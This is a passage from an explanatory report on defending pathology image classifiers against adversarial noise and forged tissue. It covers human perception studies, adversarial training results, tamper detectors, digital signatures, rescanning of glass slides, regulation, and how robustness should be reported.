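They then used weaker perturbations, with strengths from 2 to 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, choices shifted by about 3 to 7 percentage points in the direction the networks predicted. Stronger perturbations had larger effects.

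Other researchers are more sceptical. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for which images and answers people saw. Showing people two copies of the same photograph partly addresses this objection, because most of the content is identical.

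Noise might sway a pathologist slightly, but nobody has shown that it does, and even a real effect would be far from a misdiagnosis. The later experiments deliberately left people with almost no other basis for choosing, whereas a pathologist looking at an obvious tumour has plenty of other evidence. A borderline tile would be a fairer test, because a small effect might matter there. Foote and colleagues' reader test was far too small to reveal a shift of 5 points, and the larger studies used everyday photographs and lay viewers.

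### The missing study

No known study has shown pathologists whole slides with locally added tissue without warning them and recorded their diagnoses. The claim that such edits fool pathologists is therefore supported only by indirect evidence from tiles, fully generated slides, and radiologists who misread altered CT scans.

A direct test could use archived lymph node slides, so that no patient's care depended on the result. It would need four kinds:

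| Slide | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No tumour, unaltered | How often pathologists report tumour by mistake |
| Real metastasis | How often they find and report a real deposit |
| No tumour, with an added metastasis of similar size | Whether they accept the forgery |
| No tumour, with a patch redrawn as normal tissue | Whether traces of the editing alone affect their reading |

Each pathologist would see only one version of a given slide. Most slides would be unaltered, to avoid raising suspicion. The pathologists would use their usual viewing software, with every magnification and the normal clinical information available, and would report each case as they would for a real patient. They could also request further stains or sections.

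The pathologists couldn't know about the forgeries in advance, so they would have to agree to take part without learning the study's full purpose until afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve this.

The pathologists would also mark the tissue that led to each diagnosis. Without those marks, a report of "metastasis" might reflect a misreading of some other part of the node, and a report of "no tumour" might mean that the pathologist saw the added deposit and rejected it as fake, or never noticed it. The researchers would wait until they had collected the reports to ask whether anything had looked unusual. They could then warn the participants about added tissue and test detection on new slides.

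Half of the pathologists could also see a classifier's answer. Comparing the two groups would show whether seeing that answer makes pathologists more likely to accept a forged tumour as real, which the radiology experiments did not establish.

The most informative comparison would be between real and forged metastases. If pathologists report 90% of the real ones, a study would need about 140 independent readings of each kind to show that the rate for forged ones is no more than 10 percentage points lower. Twenty pathologists each reading ten slides of each kind would provide 200 readings per kind, which allows somewhat for readings of the same slide not being fully independent.

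## What protects a diagnosis from an altered image?

Until someone runs that study, a hospital can't count on its pathologists to notice forged tissue. It could train its classifier to resist alterations, use software that looks for signs of tampering, or check that the image hasn't changed since it was scanned.

### Training a classifier to resist noise

Adversarial training usually treats each image separately, but pathology images come in groups. Many tiles come from one slide and several slides may come from one patient, all with the same diagnosis. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues use these groups in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*. Their network learns to give similar features to two versions of the same tile, to tiles from the same slide, and to tiles from the same patient:

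$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\sum_{l} L_l(\theta,\,x+\delta)\Big],\qquad l\in\{\text{tile, slide, patient}\}$$

The loss $L_l$ is large when the features of the attacked tile differ from those of its partners at level $l$. The inner attack moves the features away from all three kinds of partner, and training brings them closer again. To classify a new tile, the researchers find the training tiles with the most similar features and use those tiles' labels.

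They tested the method on brain tumour images with seven classes, using 243 patients for training and 60 for testing. The images come from a laser technique (stimulated Raman histology), so these aren't H&E results. Projected gradient descent gave these accuracies, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiles** | | | |
| No adversarial training | 83.1% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
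| Adversarial training, tile level only | 44.8% | 44.7% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial training, all three levels | 66.4% | 64.1% | 57.2% |
| **Patients** | | | |
| No adversarial training | 90.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training, tile level only | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Adversarial training, all three levels | 76.7% | 78.3% | 76.7% |

Using all three levels clearly beats using tiles alone, but the protection is expensive. Without an attack, the undefended classifier got 54 of the 60 patients right and the defended one 46. Under the strongest attack, the counts were 2 and 46. If someone attacks the images of a fraction $q$ of patients, the two classifiers are equally accurate when

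$$90.0\,(1-q)+3.3\,q=76.7$$

which gives a $q$ of about 15%. For the versions that started from networks pretrained on photographs, the same calculation gives 10 to 13%. Below those rates, the undefended classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. This counts every mistake as equally harmful, which may be unfair to the defence, since an attacker can choose the patients for whom a mistake matters most. Adversarial training also cost Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues much less accuracy, though they trained against far weaker noise.

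The defence also helped when the noise came from a different network, as it would if the attacker didn't have the hospital's model. Malik and colleagues report that accuracy then fell by around 3 to 4%, compared with 25 to 30% without the defence. But they tested only closely related gradient methods, none stronger than the limit used in training, and did not test tissue edits.

### Why hardening can't stop a perfect forgery

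The method is difficult to extend to forged tissue. One could draw tumours on normal tiles and train the classifier to keep labelling those tiles "normal", but the classifier also has to recognise real tumours.

Suppose the classifier answers "normal" for a fraction $F$ of forged tumours and a fraction $R$ of real ones. Whatever the classifier, these obey

$$F-R\le d$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance between forged and real tumour images. It is 0 if the two kinds of image are statistically identical, and 1 if they never overlap. For perfect forgeries, $d$ is 0, so a classifier that rejects half of them also misses half of the real tumours. If $d$ is 0.1, rejecting half the forgeries means missing at least 40% of the real tumours.

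A classifier can reject perfect forgeries only by missing real tumours at the same rate, which would do far more harm than good at any plausible rate of forgery. If 400 slides in 1,000 show a real tumour and one shows a perfect forgery, the classifier would have to miss 200 real tumours to have an even chance of rejecting the forgery. Resisting a perfect removal would be just as harmful, because the classifier would have to answer "tumour" for tissue that looks entirely normal. Tramèr and colleagues' trade-off concerns changes of a limited size, but this one holds for a perfect forgery of any size.

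The argument doesn't apply to invisible noise, because a tumour with faint noise on it still looks nothing like normal tissue. It is also weaker for an imperfect forgery, which may contain traces of editing. But those traces have nothing to do with disease, so it makes more sense to look for them with a separate detector than with the diagnostic classifier. The detector can flag the image and leave the diagnosis open.

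### Looking for signs of noise

Babuc (2026), in *DAPHne*, describes a detector that needs no attacked images for training or calibration. It gives each image a score based on how the classifier responds:

$$S(x)=\alpha\,g(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\big(1-c(x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer, and $g$ is a rescaled measure of how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A high score means the classifier is unsure or a small change to the image could alter its answer. Babuc sets the alarm threshold at the score that 2% of unaltered validation images exceed.

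| Attack | Caught by DAPHne | Caught by low confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 2/255 | 84.6% | 62.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 4/255 | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 8/255 | 92.3% | 71.0% |
| Generative adversarial network | 81.6% | 41.8% |

The false-alarm rate was about 2% throughout, but the images showed 4,049 single cells from cervical smears and 76 colonoscopy lesions, so the results may not carry over to H&E tiles. Babuc trained the generator in the last attack to leave the tissue's overall appearance unchanged, so that attack did not add forged tissue.

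DAPHne may miss convincing tissue edits, because both parts of its score tend to fall when the classifier is very sure of its answer. This happens because the loss flattens as the probability approaches 1. Qin and colleagues' edited slides reached a tumour probability of 0.99, so the confidence part of the score would be only 0.01. An attacker who knew about the detector could also aim for high confidence when making noise. By this reasoning, stronger noise should be harder to catch, but Babuc found it easier. The only way to be sure is to test DAPHne against such an attacker, which Babuc leaves for future work.

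### Looking for forged tissue

Forensic detectors check an image for traces of manipulation and don't need to consider the diagnosis. For *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), Li, Xing and colleagues assembled 116,000 medical images, half of them AI-generated. Their detector builds on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. They added layers that respond to unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, and a step that compares each new image with 32 examples known to be real or fake.

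The detector was 97.8% accurate on tissue images, while seven other detectors trained on the same data scored between 55.6% and 84.2%. In a separate test on 100 tissue images, a pathologist scored about 74% and the detector scored 95.8%.

These figures probably overstate how well the detector works. All the fake tissue images came from one generator, trained on a collection of only 165 images. Li and colleagues therefore took additional real images from a larger collection. A detector could do well on this test just by telling the two collections apart, for example by their stain.

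Detectors also struggle with images from generators that weren't used in their training. According to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), ordinary classifiers can be nearly perfect on images from the training generator and still fail on those from other families of generator. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that one detector was 99.1% accurate on images from one generative adversarial network and 48.5% accurate on those from a newer one. Medical detectors have the same problem. *MedForge* (2026) describes one that stayed above 89% on four unfamiliar sets of medical fakes, but another, FakeVLM, labelled almost everything real.

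A local edit is even harder to detect, because most of the image is genuine. Face swaps in photographs are a rough equivalent. Six of the detectors tested in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* were more than 96% accurate on the older generator's images, but only 45 to 53% on face swaps.

Training detectors on locally edited images seems to help. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Zingarini and colleagues, who made 8,577 altered images by adding or removing lung nodules in CT scans. Detectors trained on this set could find and outline the edited regions, and kept some of this ability when test images differed from training images. According to the review, compression, resizing and new generators can reduce accuracy outside the laboratory.

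The closest work on microscopy images concerns research fraud. For *Rescind*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) built a dataset of more than 580,000 images from biomedical papers, most of them altered by software that copies, inserts or removes regions. About 207,000 are microscopy images, including stained tissue. Their detector marks the pixels it classifies as altered, which would be useful in pathology because someone could compare the marked region with the glass slide. But figures in papers are small and often compressed, and nobody seems to have tested such a detector on whole-slide images with locally added tumour.

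In a recent test on other laboratory images, neither experts nor commercial detectors reliably identified AI forgeries. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, 24 experts judged real and AI-forged pictures of protein tests and of tumours grown under the skin of animals. The experts averaged 50.5%, and the best commercial detector had an AUROC of 0.79.

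### How many alarms would be real

As with human readers, most of a detector's alarms are false if tampering is rare. Let $p$ be the share of images that someone has altered, $D$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $a$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{D\,p}{D\,p+a\,(1-p)}$$

If a hospital checked 100,000 images a year and someone had altered 10 of them, it would catch about 8 of the 10 with DAPHne's rates for the generator-based attack. It would also get 2,000 false alarms, so only 0.4% of alarms would be real.

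Screening papers for fraud is easier in this respect. Nandi and Natarajan cite an estimate that up to 3.8% of biomedical papers contain altered images. At 3.8%, about 62% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

False alarms are a bigger problem on whole slides because they add up across tiles. If a detector checks 1,000 tiles and wrongly flags 2% of them, an unaltered slide gets 20 false alarms on average. To keep false alarms to 2% of slides, the rate for each tile would have to be about 1 in 50,000, assuming the errors are independent. Raising the threshold that far would make the detector miss more attacks. Ignoring isolated alarms isn't safe either, because Liu and colleagues changed the diagnosis of many slides by altering one tile in a thousand.

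How much the false alarms matter depends on what the hospital does after each one. Repeating the biopsy would be unacceptable. Looking at the glass slide again would be tedious but possible, because the 2,008 alarms in the hospital example come to about 8 per working day.

### Signing the image

A digital signature lets software detect an altered image without judging how it looks. When the scanner finishes a slide, it computes a hash, which is a short string of digits that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key. The viewing software computes the hash again and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the check fails.

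An altered file fails the check no matter how good the forgery is, whether the change is faint noise, a single altered tile or a perfect tumour. The check would also help against an extortionist who claims to have altered a few scans in an archive, because the hospital could check every file.

The idea of signing images dates back to at least 2011, when *Reversible Region of Non-Interest (RONI) Watermarking for Authentication of DICOM Images* described a "trustworthy camera" that signs each picture with a built-in chip and suggested using the concept for medical images in legal and insurance disputes. (DICOM is a standard format for medical images.) The paper also describes watermarks, which hide identifying information in the pixels, where it is hard to separate from the image. Because a watermark alters the image, it has to be fully reversible or avoid the parts a doctor needs.

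Checking every tile of a whole-slide image each time someone opens it would be slow. The scanner could instead hash each tile, combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and sign that one. In a slide of 150,000 tiles, the viewer could then check any one tile with about 18 extra hashes.

The signature has to cover the patient or specimen identifier as well as the image. Otherwise, someone could attach a genuine, correctly signed tumour image to another patient's record. But hospitals have good reasons to remove identifiers. *Anonymization of Whole Slide Images in Histopathology for Research and Education* (2022) explains that a slide file always contains a picture of the slide's label, with its ID, and sometimes digitised label text. Removing the label picture or text breaks a signature on the whole file, even though the tissue image is unchanged. One solution is to sign the tissue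 image separately and then sign a record that links it to the specimen.

Compression and conversion to another format also invalidate the signature. Software that compresses or converts an image would have to check the old signature first, then sign the result and log what it did. The logs form an audit trail, which can also show who replaced a file and when. The logs are useful only if the person who altered the image can't alter them too, so the hospital should keep them on a separate system.

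A signature does not detect changes made before the scanner signs the image or after the viewer checks it. For instance, an attacker might control the scanner's software or add noise in memory just before the classifier runs. An attacker who steals the secret key can sign forgeries. If the wrong patient's slide goes into the scanner, the signature will still be valid.

### Going back to the glass

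The stained slide and the wax block serve as a backup for as long as the laboratory keeps them. Each way of using them answers a different doubt:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescan the slide, or view it under a microscope | Noise or edits in the image file | A mislabelled slide; another patient's tissue on the glass |
| Cut a new section from the block | A mislabelled slide; foreign tissue that reached only the first slide | A tiny deposit that is absent from the new section; foreign tissue inside the block |
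| Apply a more specific stain | Whether doubtful cells are the suspected type | Whose tissue it is |

Two scans of the same slide never match pixel for pixel, because focus and alignment vary slightly, so a simple comparison of the files would flag every slide. Comparing structures is more useful, because a gland that appears in the stored image but not on the glass can't be a scanning error. Running the classifier on a rescan also shows whether noise caused its original answer. If it finds no tumour in the stored image but finds one in the rescan, something is wrong with the file or the classifier is unstable, and a pathologist should look.

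The original slide is a useful backup only if someone has a reason to check it. A hospital could rescan slides at random, but rescanning 1% of them gives only a 1% chance of catching any particular forgery. With 100 forgeries, the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so random checks are better at detecting widespread tampering than at protecting an individual patient.

If a tumour has been added to an image, a pathologist could confirm the diagnosis on the original glass slide before surgery or chemotherapy, which would prevent treatment for a tumour that isn't there. Digital signatures matter most for tumours erased from images, because no planned treatment prompts a check and there are usually too many slides that appear tumour-free to recheck them all by hand.

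### Rules in force in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) is mainly about protecting devices and their data. The guidance isn't binding, but US law requires makers of internet-capable devices to plan for security flaws, release fixes and list their software components.

The guidance recommends that devices verify the source of information and check that nobody has altered it in storage or in transit. It warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, simple checksums that catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes. Breaking into one device shouldn't reveal the secret keys of others, and devices should store security logs elsewhere so that investigators can use them later.

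The main limitation of signatures is that, as FDA also states, they "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". For example, a scan of the wrong patient's tissue can still be correctly signed.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and includes adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. A pathology classifier generally counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale and is either a medical device or a safety component of one.

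That requirement won't apply to such products until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. A classifier already on the market when the requirement takes effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

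Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. Noise that hides a tumour clearly fits that description. A perfectly forged tumour fits only if regulators judge the model's answer by whether the patient has a tumour, rather than by whether the image shows one.

### What a robustness report should contain

A useful report on a classifier would keep three kinds of test apart, because the right response differs.

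In the noise tests, the correct label stays the same. The report should give the attack strength with its pixel scale, and the accuracy on clean images, images with random noise and attacked images. Testers should save each attacked image as an ordinary file and reopen it, since rounding can erase very faint noise. They should also test any defence against an attacker who knows about it, and confirm that pathologists still give the altered images their original labels.

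In the tissue-edit tests, an edit may change the correct label, so several pathologists should label each edited image blind, with "neither" as an option. The testers then compare the classifier's answer with the pathologists' label. The tests should include images with added tumours and images with tumours removed, along with unedited tissue and real tumours of similar size.

The third kind of test covers changes that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as a heavier stain, a different scanner, rotation, compression or a scrap of another patient's tissue. The report should list the result for each change separately, because an average, like the Biology-to-Nuisance Ratio, depends heavily on which changes are included.

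Results should come with error margins based on the number of patients, not the number of tiles. Malik and colleagues' 76.7% comes from 60 patients, so its margin is about 11 percentage points either way.

Combining the three kinds of test into one score would hide the failures that matter. Here are two invented classifiers:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under noise | 95% | 80% |
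| Correct on edited tissue, by the pathologists' new label | 50% | 80% |
| Correct after a change of stain | 95% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Classifier A does very well on tests of noise and stain, but it gets half of the edited images wrong. If it does equally badly on real tumours of the same kind, it is unsafe even if nobody attacks the hospital. Classifier B follows changes in tissue better, but a different stain or faint noise makes it wrong one time in five. A hospital with several scanners would need to fix that before using it.
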